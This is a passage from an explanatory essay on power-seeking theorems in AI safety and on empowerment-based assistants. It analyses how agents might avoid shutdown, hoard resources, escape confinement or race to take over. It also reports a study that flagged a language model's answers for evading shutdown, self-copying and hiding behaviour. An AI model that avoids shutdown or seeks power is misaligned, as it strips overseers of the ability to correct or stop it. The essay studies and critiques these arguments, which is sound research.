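Even that is generous, because it assumes that the agent can reach the best end state as soon as it has identified it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli make the same assumption when their assistant follows an optimal policy from the moment it learns its reward function. But an agent can know its reward function without knowing an optimal policy for it. A chess program has the reward function from the start, with checkmate worth 1, but still lacks an optimal policy. Minsky's machine also had its exact goal from the start,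 so revealing the goal to it would have added no information.

Turner and colleagues recognise that their definition of POWER counts policies the agent may be unable to find. By that definition, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. An appendix sketches a version of POWER that counts only policies the agent can find.

Calculating POWER does not solve the problem either. It requires the best achievable value for every reward function in the distribution, and an agent that cannot work this out for its own goal is very unlikely to do so for thousands of others. The theorem is more useful to such an agent because it replaces the calculation with a check on the layout of the environment. An agent at the junction can see, without solving any planning problem, that the right-hand room allows everything the left-hand room does. This supports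 one step of the argument for gathering resources first, the claim that an agent can plan to keep its options open when it cannot plan for its goal. The agent still needs some prospect of choosing well among those options later, and the theorem assumes that it can.

### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

The 2021 paper became part of a larger argument about danger from AI. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, people will have strong incentives to build powerful artificial agents, but will find it much harder to build agents whose goals match people's than agents that only look good enough to use. Some of the agents that only look good enough will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this argument needs a far stronger claim than either Bostrom or Turner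 and colleagues have established.

Thorstad separates three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as money or survival, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it, but the larger argument depends on the third.

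The second claim may not follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The hash-searching agent that would scrap its extra computers for one paperclip is an extreme case of this. The step from the second claim to the third is even harder to justify. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few would seize it if doing so greatly harmed others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the human race. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

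Thorstad has three objections to the theorem itself. The first is that it doesn't prove what the larger argument needs. It shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop an agent already bent on taking over, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to want to take over. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve whatever it wants, and an agent may want to save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

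The second objection uses an invented environment in which Dreamland replaces the shutdown state. Dreamland is a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and the agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything outside it, so by the theorem most reward functions send the agent there. In the earlier example, with 100 dream states and nine other end states, a patient agent with independent rewards would end up in Dreamland about 92 per cent of the time.

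Defenders of the theorem could accept that result, but then people could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the agent about it. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all those dream states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but notes that it gives up the method of counting states. If a hundred dream states count as one, we learn little from the fact that a model contains one shutdown state and nine others.

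This seems to me the most damaging of the three for the 90 per cent figure, though less so for the proof.

The proof is sound for any environment that meets its conditions, but the percentages depend on how finely someone chooses to divide the world into states. Dream states that an agent values equally add nothing to its options, just as dishes that always have the same value add nothing to a menu. Treating shutdown as a single state, on the other hand, may be too coarse, because the rest of the world carries on after a machine is off. A cleaning robot that cares about the house may prefer being off in a clean house to being on in a dirty one.

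### Do relabelled goals tell us about real ones?

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on relabelled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives the values of a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. Nobody would conclude from this that Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, because these values came from upbringing and learning, which were never likely to shuffle them at random.

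Thorstad (2024) made a similar point about designers in an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. People want to know how machines will behave given the choices that designers actually make. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that some relabelled goals may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good ones. They added that it may still be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. So the first and third objections apply mainly to conclusions that go beyond the theorem.

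Turner went further in an online explanation, comparing the choice of a reward function to typing on a computer that usually explodes when somebody types a random string. A thesis isn't random, but a careful person would still find out what causes the explosions before typing one. This is a fair argument for caution, but it gives no estimate of how often typing a thesis would make the computer explode.

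On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of the same explanation, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and a signal strengthens whatever scored well. Reward is the agent's goal in the theorem, whereas Turner came to see it as controlling how strongly each experience changes the program. On that view, the trained program need not have reward as a goal.

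Turner (2024) went on to attack counting arguments in general in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a March essay about claims that AI threatens human survival. One example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible sums, and the number of ways to answer them all while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get nearly every other sum wrong, so a counting argument predicts that the network will fail. In practice such networks learn to add, because training strongly favours some solutions over others, and counting ignores this.

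Readers disputed both parts of the essay in the comments. One replied that researchers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, so it would be odd to rely on them failing to do so. Another pointed to programs such as AlphaGo, which explicitly search ahead for moves that lead to reward. Several said defenders of counting arguments had never meant to count functions in this way. Turner agreed with one reader that training a system on the outcomes of its actions for a very long time, until it learned to pursue goals in general, could be a very bad idea.

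The arithmetic example is a good reason not to read the 90 per cent figure as a forecast about trained machines, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Training can go wrong in ways unrelated to random relabelling, and Thorstad describes one that involves resources. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. It didn't need to reason about future options to do this, because keys had gone together with success during training, much as food and status went together with having descendants. Thorstad replies that the agent was very simple, and that a system trained on most of human knowledge would be far less likely to make this mistake.

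*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) provides some evidence about how larger systems change during training. The study gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, released from successive points in its training. The tasks invite answers that involve behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself or hiding unwanted behaviour, and a second model flagged the answers that did. The share flagged was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38 per cent after it had trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. During that stage the share rose to 46 per cent by step 200, then fell to 12 per cent in the final version.

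The rate changed almost fourfold while the tasks stayed the same, and the longest stretch of reinforcement learning lowered it. Counting possible goals does not predict either the rise or the fall. The result comes mostly from one small model, although a preliminary test of a larger one also found a drop, from 36 to 22 per cent. The answers are only text, so a flagged answer does not establish that the model has the corresponding goal. When Alparslan and colleagues had another model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on 88 per cent of those from the final version but only 55 per cent of those from step 200.

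## Planners that cannot find the best policy

The 2021 theorem describes agents that always follow the best available policy, which an agent with an intractable goal cannot do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They argue that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing the agent's goal would change what the agent does, not on how well the agent plans.

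The simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end the game at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player scores the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. A player that always takes the highest score goes left and dies. Swapping the ghost's and cherry's scores makes the player go right instead. There are six ways to assign the three scores to the three outcomes, and the player survives under four of them.

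Turner and Tadepalli then allow almost any decision rule in place of "take the highest score". A rule takes some adjustable setting θ, such as a list of scores, and gives the probability that the agent picks each outcome. Let A be one set of outcomes (here only the ghost) and B another (the two fruits). The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every setting θ,

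if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

So whenever a setting makes the agent favour the ghost, applying the same rearrangement to that setting makes the agent favour the fruit. The rearrangement never turns two different settings into the same one, so at least as many versions of any setting favour B as favour A. This is the pairing argument from the two rooms, but it doesn't assume that the agent plans perfectly.

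If n rearrangements all work and never lead to the same setting, at least n times as many versions favour B. Pac-Man has two such rearrangements, one for each fruit, which fits the count of four to two. This result also settled the 2021 paper's conjecture that an action with 500 times as many options should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

### Rules that plan badly

The result covers any agent that chooses using only the expected scores of its options. One such agent always picks the outcome with the lowest score. A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks outcomes with high scores but sometimes makes mistakes, and it makes worse mistakes less often. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. Other agents draw a few outcomes at random and take the best of them, or pick at random from the top tenth of all outcomes.

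Here is the player's chance of surviving under several of these rules:

| Rule | Ghost scores 10 | Ghost scores 5 | Ghost scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Any score of 3 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Random outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every row averages two-thirds. A rule that uses only the scores treats the three outcomes alike, so it picks the ghost a third of the time across all the ways of assigning the scores.

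The tendency therefore holds for agents that plan badly, and even for agents that plan to do as badly as possible. The player that aims for the lowest score stays alive in four cases out of six and ends up with the outcome it values least. So the tendency doesn't show that survival is good for the agent or give the agent a reason to stay alive, though it may help an observer predict what the agent will do.

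These agents are also more capable than they seem. The one that chooses at random picks an outcome and then carries out a policy that reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Pac-Man would die half the time if it tossed a coin at the junction, compared with a third of the time when it picks an outcome at random. The rules allow an agent to choose its outcome badly, provided that it can reach the one it chooses. An agent with an intractable goal may know which outcome it wants but be unable to work out how to reach it.

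### Agents that a new goal would not change

The result does not cover some rules. For example, it excludes a player that always goes left, because changing its scores never changes what it does. The result for agents that pick from the top tenth also requires them to start from a list in which every outcome is equally likely. Suppose instead that the ghost has a weight of 98 per cent in the starting list, each of the two fruits has 1 per cent, and the player picks from the top half by weight. Even when the ghost has the lowest score, the fruits fill only 2 of the 50 percentage points in the top half. The ghost fills the other 48, so the player dies 96 per cent of the time.

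A more realistic exception comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. The game gives points so rarely that it is very hard for learning programs. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never got out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli imagine rewarding such a program for the items it holds at the end. However those rewards were assigned, DQN would not leave the room, because it never finds anything outside.

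A program that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, so swapping their rewards makes it leave. The program that explores better is therefore retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that retargetability is much of what makes an algorithm impressive, and that more capable programs will therefore show stronger tendencies to seek power. In 2022, they thought trained agents were not yet dangerous in this way only because the agents could not learn the long sequences of actions involved.

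An agent pursuing an intractable goal is in much the same position as DQN. If an agent that wants the hash of the universe to be zero started wanting it to be one instead, it would have no better idea how to achieve that, so it would have no reason to change its behavior. We can't use retargetability to predict whether this agent gathers resources, which depends on what it does by default.

Limited foresight can reverse the tendency. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If a program compares only the immediate rewards of the five actions, and those rewards all differ, it climbs down under only a fifth of the possible ways to assign them to the actions. A program that compares the screens it could reach much later will usually climb down, because a dead player can't reach most of them. Both programs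 are retargetable, the first over actions and the second over outcomes, but only the second tends to stay alive.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that a planning method that would find the best policy if it ran forever will show the tendency after some finite time. That seems likely, but an agent with an intractable goal may have to stop calculating long before then.

An informal argument may apply to more agents than the theorem does. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an agent can fall short of perfect rationality in many ways and still respond to the usefulness of power, and rules of thumb may be enough. An agent that can do many things at once might also pursue power alongside a more direct route to its goal. The argument is plausible for money, because an agent doesn't need to search far to discover that money is useful, but less plausible for an unusual plan that the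 agent would have to work out for itself.

### Goals that training leaves open

In these examples somebody gives the agent its scores, whereas a trained program ends up with whatever goal its training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether such a program would still avoid shutdown. They consider the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the program's behaviour in training was the best possible.

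In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. This training was compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent arrives somewhere new. One action shuts it down, and the others lead only to states it never saw in training. Since training did not involve these states, exchanging the rewards of any two of them gives another goal in the set. The proof then goes as follows:

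1. The shutdown state pays its reward once. Other states pay again each time the agent returns. If the agent is patient enough, its discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one.
2. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown's reward must be larger than the reward for a single visit to that other state.
3. Exchange the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger one again and again, so shutdown is no longer best.
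4. If there are n states of this kind, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that do not. At most one goal in n + 1 leads the agent to shut down.

The agent does not need to be extremely patient. If a state is five steps away and the agent can stay there, the state counts whenever γ is above about 0.725. With 99 such states, at least 99 per cent of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

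Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and training selects that goal at random from the compatible set. States and actions are finite in number, no reward is negative, and the agent is patient. The agent also cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The ban on negative rewards is important. If every state had a negative reward, an agent that shut down would receive a negative reward only once, while an agent that carried on would receive one at every step. A sufficiently patient agent would then shut down under every goal in the set. This problem did not arise in the two-room example because the agent there kept receiving the shutdown state's reward forever.

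The random choice of goal is harder to defend, and CoinRun seems to count against it. The agents that ran past the coin kept doing something that had worked in training, so their preferences about unfamiliar levels were not random. Thorstad expects many of the objections to the 2021 theorem to apply to later theorems that extend it, and the objection to relabelled goals clearly applies here.

Krakovna and Kramar's agent is also a perfect planner. It may have the wrong goal, but in the new state it finds the best policy for that goal. Their theorem relaxes the assumption about where goals come from but still assumes perfect planning, which an agent with an intractable goal cannot do.

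### Power that an agent can use

A limited planner that tries to keep its options open has to know which options are worth anything to it. In a short talk, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, described someone facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. Some bizarre series of twitches would probably exploit weaknesses in the soldiers' brains and incapacitate them all. Because the best policy starts with those twitches, the usual measure gives the person a great deal of power, though nobody in that position would agree.

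Turner proposes measuring how well the person's own way of planning could achieve various goals. The twitches then no longer count, because the person could never work them out. In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues represent the agent's planning procedure as a function, *pol*, which takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would follow. POWER relative to *pol* is the average reward per step that these policies earn across many reward functions. When *pol* always returns the best policy, this is ordinary POWER.

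They illustrate the difference with an agent that can first go left or right. On the left, half of its actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. There are 10^(10^10) actions, a one followed by ten billion zeros. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon know how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but it will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

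If the agent is patient and the rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, its power is as follows:

| What the agent knows | After going left | After going right | Before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

A perfect planner has more power on the right, where it can choose among three end states, but the limited planner has more on the left because it can reach only one end state on the right. The last column also rises from 1/2 to 5/6 although the environment stays the same, so learning to plan better is a way to gain power, and it may be the best way for a limited agent.

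Suppose the agent has to go left or right now, but has a probability r of discovering the two rare actions before it has to use them. Going right is then worth 1/2 + r/4 on average and going left is worth 2/3, so right is better only if r is above 2/3. The agent should therefore give up options it can already use for a larger number that it can't yet use only if it is fairly confident of learning to use them in time.

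But these figures are averages over many goals, and the agent has only one. If it values the third end state at 1 and everything else at 0, going left has no value, although it gives the limited planner more power on average. Going right is nearly as bad, because at 10^18 tries a second for ten billion years the agent could test only about 3 × 10^35 actions. Even filling the universe with computers would not make a noticeable difference.

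Information would help, though. A number with ten billion digits takes up about four gigabytes, so the right action would fit on a memory stick. The agent would have a good reason to earn money if someone was willing to sell it that file, but money would be as useless as computers if nobody had it. Resources help with an intractable goal only if the agent can later find a use for them, which depends on the kind of resources as well as the amount. A more powerful computer could improve the agent's planning for thousands of other goals, and so raise its average power, without making it more likely to achieve this one.

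The measure is hard to apply in practice. After the talk, Ben Pace said he was not sure how to define which solutions a person can find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but had no clean answer. Daniel Filan pointed out that a program trained to play an Atari game has no obvious place to put in a different goal, so it isn't clear how to test it on many goals. Turner agreed, and defended the measure mainly as a way to understand what people mean by power.

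Rob Miles asked whether an agent locked in a box already has the power it would have outside if it has a good plan for getting out. Turner replied that an agent with consistent beliefs should not expect its power to grow, because it has already allowed for whatever it expects to happen. It gains power when something surprises it, for example when escape looks too hard and then someone opens the box. By the same reasoning, an agent with a workable plan to buy and use a computer already has the power the computer will give it. If it has no idea what it would do with the computer, the purchase gives it power only if it later finds a use it did not expect.

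### Would a pure hoarder do better?

An agent that does expect to find a use for resources may have to compete for them with agents that want only resources. Someone might object that these hoarders will always be better at acquiring resources than an agent that wants them in order to make paperclips. If so, the most successful agents will all be hoarders, even if other goals are possible, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

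Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers this by following a paperclip maker's plans down to the smallest step. Its final goal, U₀, is to have as many paperclips as possible for as long as possible. Under that comes a chain of subgoals, W₁, W₂ and so on, which includes these:

- W₁: get control of matter
- W₂: explore the universe to find matter
- W₃: build interstellar probes
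- W₁₀: gather the materials for a probe in one place
- W₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart carrying titanium
- W₂₅: move the left controller upward.

Each step has to avoid interfering with the steps above it. For example, the rails shouldn't use titanium that the probe needs. The hoarder also has to build probes and lay rails, so it needs nearly the same chain and checks. It differs only in its top goal, which is U₁, "acquire and hoard resources", instead of U₀.

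Most of the thinking goes into questions such as how to build a probe. Someone laying rails can usually ignore what the titanium is for. An exception is a plan to build a separate superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails. An agent considering plans like that would have to check the distant consequences, whether its own goal was to make paperclips or to hoard resources.

Arbital compares this with chess. The best programs search for the move that gives the best chance of winning, and protect the queen when that helps. They do not choose moves through a competition between one part that always tries to protect the queen and another that always tries to control the centre.

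Some final goals may need more checking than making paperclips does. Arbital's example is an agent that wants people to have good lives and so has to make sure that none of the computations it runs are sentient. Suppose, for illustration, that these checks add 5 per cent to the computation its thinking requires. The agent can do the extra computation. It could avoid it by building helpers that only hoard resources, but those helpers would never give the resources back.

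The argument is convincing for paperclips because it is easy to tell whether a pile of steel can still be used to make them. This is harder to tell when the agent cannot plan for its goal. Someone trying to prove a theorem doesn't know whether the proof will need more computers, a better library or a particular mathematician, and so can't check whether a given purchase would hinder the proof. One response is to keep resources in a form that is easy to exchange, such as money, though this may have a drawback that a pure hoarder would avoid.

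### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

In the comments below Arbital's article on the orthogonality thesis, two researchers argued about how large such losses might be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) was surprised at how confident other readers were in the thesis. He found it easier to believe if "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a crude search on unlimited computers. If the agents also had to be highly efficient, he thought 99 per cent confidence was "clearly crazy".

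Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maker to think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equal technology. Christiano replied that he meant a stricter standard, under which the gap shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He would say only "very likely" even for 50 per cent efficiency. He also thought human values were a more likely exception to the thesis than paperclips.

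Yudkowsky answered that he had not said 99 per cent lightly, and asked what kind of failure Christiano had in mind. In his last comment in the Arbital discussion, Christiano gave three possibilities:

- A powerful agent may have many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. An agent with an overarching goal has to keep suppressing these. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could let them compete, and save the effort.
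- Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what the agent perceives. Redirecting them towards the outside world might use up a constant share of the agent's resources.
- It may be impossible to build large, general-purpose parts that work equally well for any goal. Each part might need to contain some information about the goal, which would make complicated goals more expensive than simple ones.

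The last possibility directly challenges Arbital's chain, in which the part that moves the controller needs no information about paperclips. Christiano imagines a system that uses only a billionth of its storage to describe its goal. If the goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the same fraction applies to each part of the system, any part with less than 10^12 bits of storage (about 125 gigabytes) would have to work without a full description. An agent can shorten the description of a complicated goal by pointing to it, as in "whatever is written in that envelope", but the pointer may still be longer than a description of the simplest goals.

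Christiano did not claim that any of these was true. He mainly argued that nobody understood the subject well enough to be so confident. The only robust argument he saw for the thesis concerned agents with unlimited computing power, and it has no bearing on efficiency.

### A race with a 5 per cent handicap

Christiano nevertheless thought that a 5 per cent loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, where the more productive one wins. Productivity varies a lot by luck. Suppose its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of two.

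The difference between the two projects' logarithms then has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. A 5 per cent handicap shifts the average difference by ln 0.95, or about −0.051. The handicapped project therefore wins with probability

Φ(−0.051 / 0.98) ≈ 0.48

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no handicap the probability would be 0.50, so the loss is about two percentage points. Christiano combined this with his other views and put the overall cost at tenths of a per cent.

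The same formula gives very different answers for larger handicaps:

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.0001 per cent | about 10^-45 |

Christiano was more worried about the bottom of the table. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. He saw this as a reason to aim for no loss of effectiveness unless that proved impossible.

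Christiano noted that even a 5 per cent handicap can matter more than the toy model suggests. If luck changes from month to month, it averages out over a long race, so the handicap has more effect. With 100 independent periods, the handicapped project's chance of winning falls to about 30 per cent. The handicap also matters more when there are many competitors. In a race among 100 otherwise equal projects, it cuts a project's chance from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, a much larger relative loss than in a race between two.

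The effect would also add up over repeated races. Suppose that half of a large population are hoarders and half have some further goal that puts them at a 5 per cent disadvantage. They meet in random pairs, and each loser copies the winner's goal. After 50 rounds, about 89 per cent would be hoarders. Even if Arbital is right that a further goal is only a very small disadvantage, competition could gradually eliminate the agents that have one if it went on for long enough without interruption.

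An agent with an intractable goal might withstand competition better than most. A paperclip maker eventually has to turn its steel into paperclips, and then it falls behind a rival that reinvests everything. An agent still looking for a way to pursue its goal has nothing to spend its resources on except the search. If the search uses few resources, the agent can reinvest almost as much as that rival, and an observer would find it hard to tell the two apart until the search succeeded.

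## Helping a person whose goals cannot be inferred

An assistant also has an intractable goal if its job is to get someone what they want and it cannot work out what that is. It then has no way to choose the right actions. Some researchers have proposed that it should instead increase the person's options. This has an advantage over gathering options for oneself, because the person who will choose among them probably knows what they want. An agent that cannot compute how to reach its own goal may never be able to choose well among the options it has kept.

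### Why guessing the goal goes wrong

The usual approach is to infer the goal from behaviour. The assistant starts with a list of possible goals, predicts what someone with each goal would do, and gives more weight to the goals whose predictions match what the person does. In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that people may not act as the assistant's model expects, and that their true goal may not be on the list.

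A longer list of possible goals is harder to use. In a grid of five by five cells, a person might be heading for any of 25 places. If they would be content with any of several cells, each set of cells is a possible goal, and there are more than 33 million of them. The assistant has to solve a planning problem for each one to predict how the person would behave. Watching the person doesn't narrow the list much, because a step in one of four directions carries at most two bits of information. Telling all the goals apart takes at least 13 steps, but crossing the grid from corner to corner takes only eight.

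Du and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to reach room C, but the robot guesses room B and opens only door B. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open doors B and C. It would leave door A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as door C.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

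In Du and colleagues' first experiment, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person who tried to walk straight to a goal. The assistant could move the blocks and could see everything except the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by running 1,000 random trials from a position and counting the different arrangements that resulted. The researchers tested each kind of assistant in 100 trials with random goals. The average step counts in brackets exclude failed trials.

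| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every possible cell | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Inference works best when the list of possible goals is short and includes the true one. It can also fail permanently. For example, if the assistant puts a block on the person's true goal and the person waits next to it, the assistant gets no new clue about the goal. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would move the block.

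Counting arrangements doesn't work where positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues also tried a faster estimate. The assistant runs a few random sequences of actions and measures how widely the end states are spread, using their variance. Variance is only a rough measure of choice. Two possible end points at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, while three at 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of 0.67, although three outcomes offer more choice than two. The estimate also assumes that chance affects every state equally. Otherwise a place where the wind scatters a craft at random would look like one where the pilot has a lot of control. In the block experiment, the success rate with the faster estimate was still at least 99 per cent, but the person needed more steps.

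They tested this version in Lunar Lander, a hard video game in which a player uses thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player. It could not see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. Twenty people played 50 games with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a small reward for the spread of end positions. Their success rate was 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the rewarded one, which had learned to slow and steady the craft, making it easier to steer.

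With a simulated pilot that kept repeating its previous action, however, the two copilots did about equally well (38.4 and 37.3 per cent). When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere. Both copilots also received a reward during training for landing at the right site. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment is a useful addition to that reward when the assistant can't see the goal, but doesn't test whether empowerment can fully replace it.

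### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the quantity itself. Ordinary empowerment measures how much a person could influence the future if they chose their actions for that purpose. Effective empowerment measures how much their actual choices influence it:

E = 𝔼[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average if γ is 0.9. As before, I is mutual information in bits.

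Suppose a person uses each of two doors equally often, and the doors lead to different rooms. Their choice carries one bit of information about where they will end up. If crates block both rooms, so that the person always ends up back in the hall, the choice carries none. An assistant scored on this information should therefore move the crates. But the score also depends on the person's habits. Someone who takes the left door 90 per cent of the time scores only 0.47 bits, and someone who always takes it scores zero. An assistant could therefore raise the score by making a decided person indecisive, without giving them access to any more rooms.

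Calculating E directly would require a good model of the person and their surroundings. Myers and colleagues instead train three neural networks on recorded experience. One summarises the current situation together with the person's action, one summarises it without that action, and one summarises a later situation. Training rewards the first two for matching the later situation that really followed and not situations from other moments. The difference between the two matches estimates

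log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)].

If an outcome has a 50 per cent chance after the person's action, and a 12.5 per cent chance averaged over the actions they might have taken, the ratio is 4, or two bits. The assistant receives this number as its reward and learns by trial and error.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what the person wants. If γ is close enough to 1, then

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

where J is the person's average reward, e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. The average runs over many possible reward functions that favour no state in advance. The proof also assumes that the person could eventually reach any state.

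The result only sets a lower bound on the average. Quadrupling E doubles the bound, but someone already well above it could still do worse as E increases. The bound also doesn't protect a person whose goal is unusual, because it applies only to the average. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extends the bound to language-model agents, with the same assumption that rewards are uniform across states.

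The method did well in practice. With more blocks in the grid, it beat the variance estimate, which did worse than moving blocks at random. In three kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the average scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
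| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison because it easily beat both established methods in the cramped room. Effective empowerment scored 21 to 40 per cent more than random actions. These tests used a program that imitated human players instead of a real person, so they don't establish how well the method would help real people.

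### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

A later experiment did involve real people. Programmers often accept a long suggestion from a language model and then have to fix the part that was based on a wrong guess. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to write the obvious part and then stop.

The method cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^−η. The researchers choose η, and a value of 0.32 sets the limit at about 0.8. If the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.92, but all four have a probability of 0.46, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the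 programmer.

Empowerment measures how much a person's choices influence the future, and a choice anyone could predict carries little information about that future. Writing predictable text for people therefore saves them effort without taking much influence away from them. But a choice that is hard to predict does not always have much influence. The name of a variable may be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, so the assistant stops writing at both, even though the name usually matters less.

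Ellis and colleagues first had another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, play the programmer on 554 problems. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Gemma had also written the 4,138 solutions in the training data, which could have made it unusually easy to predict, but the method also performed best when a different model played the programmer.

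Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

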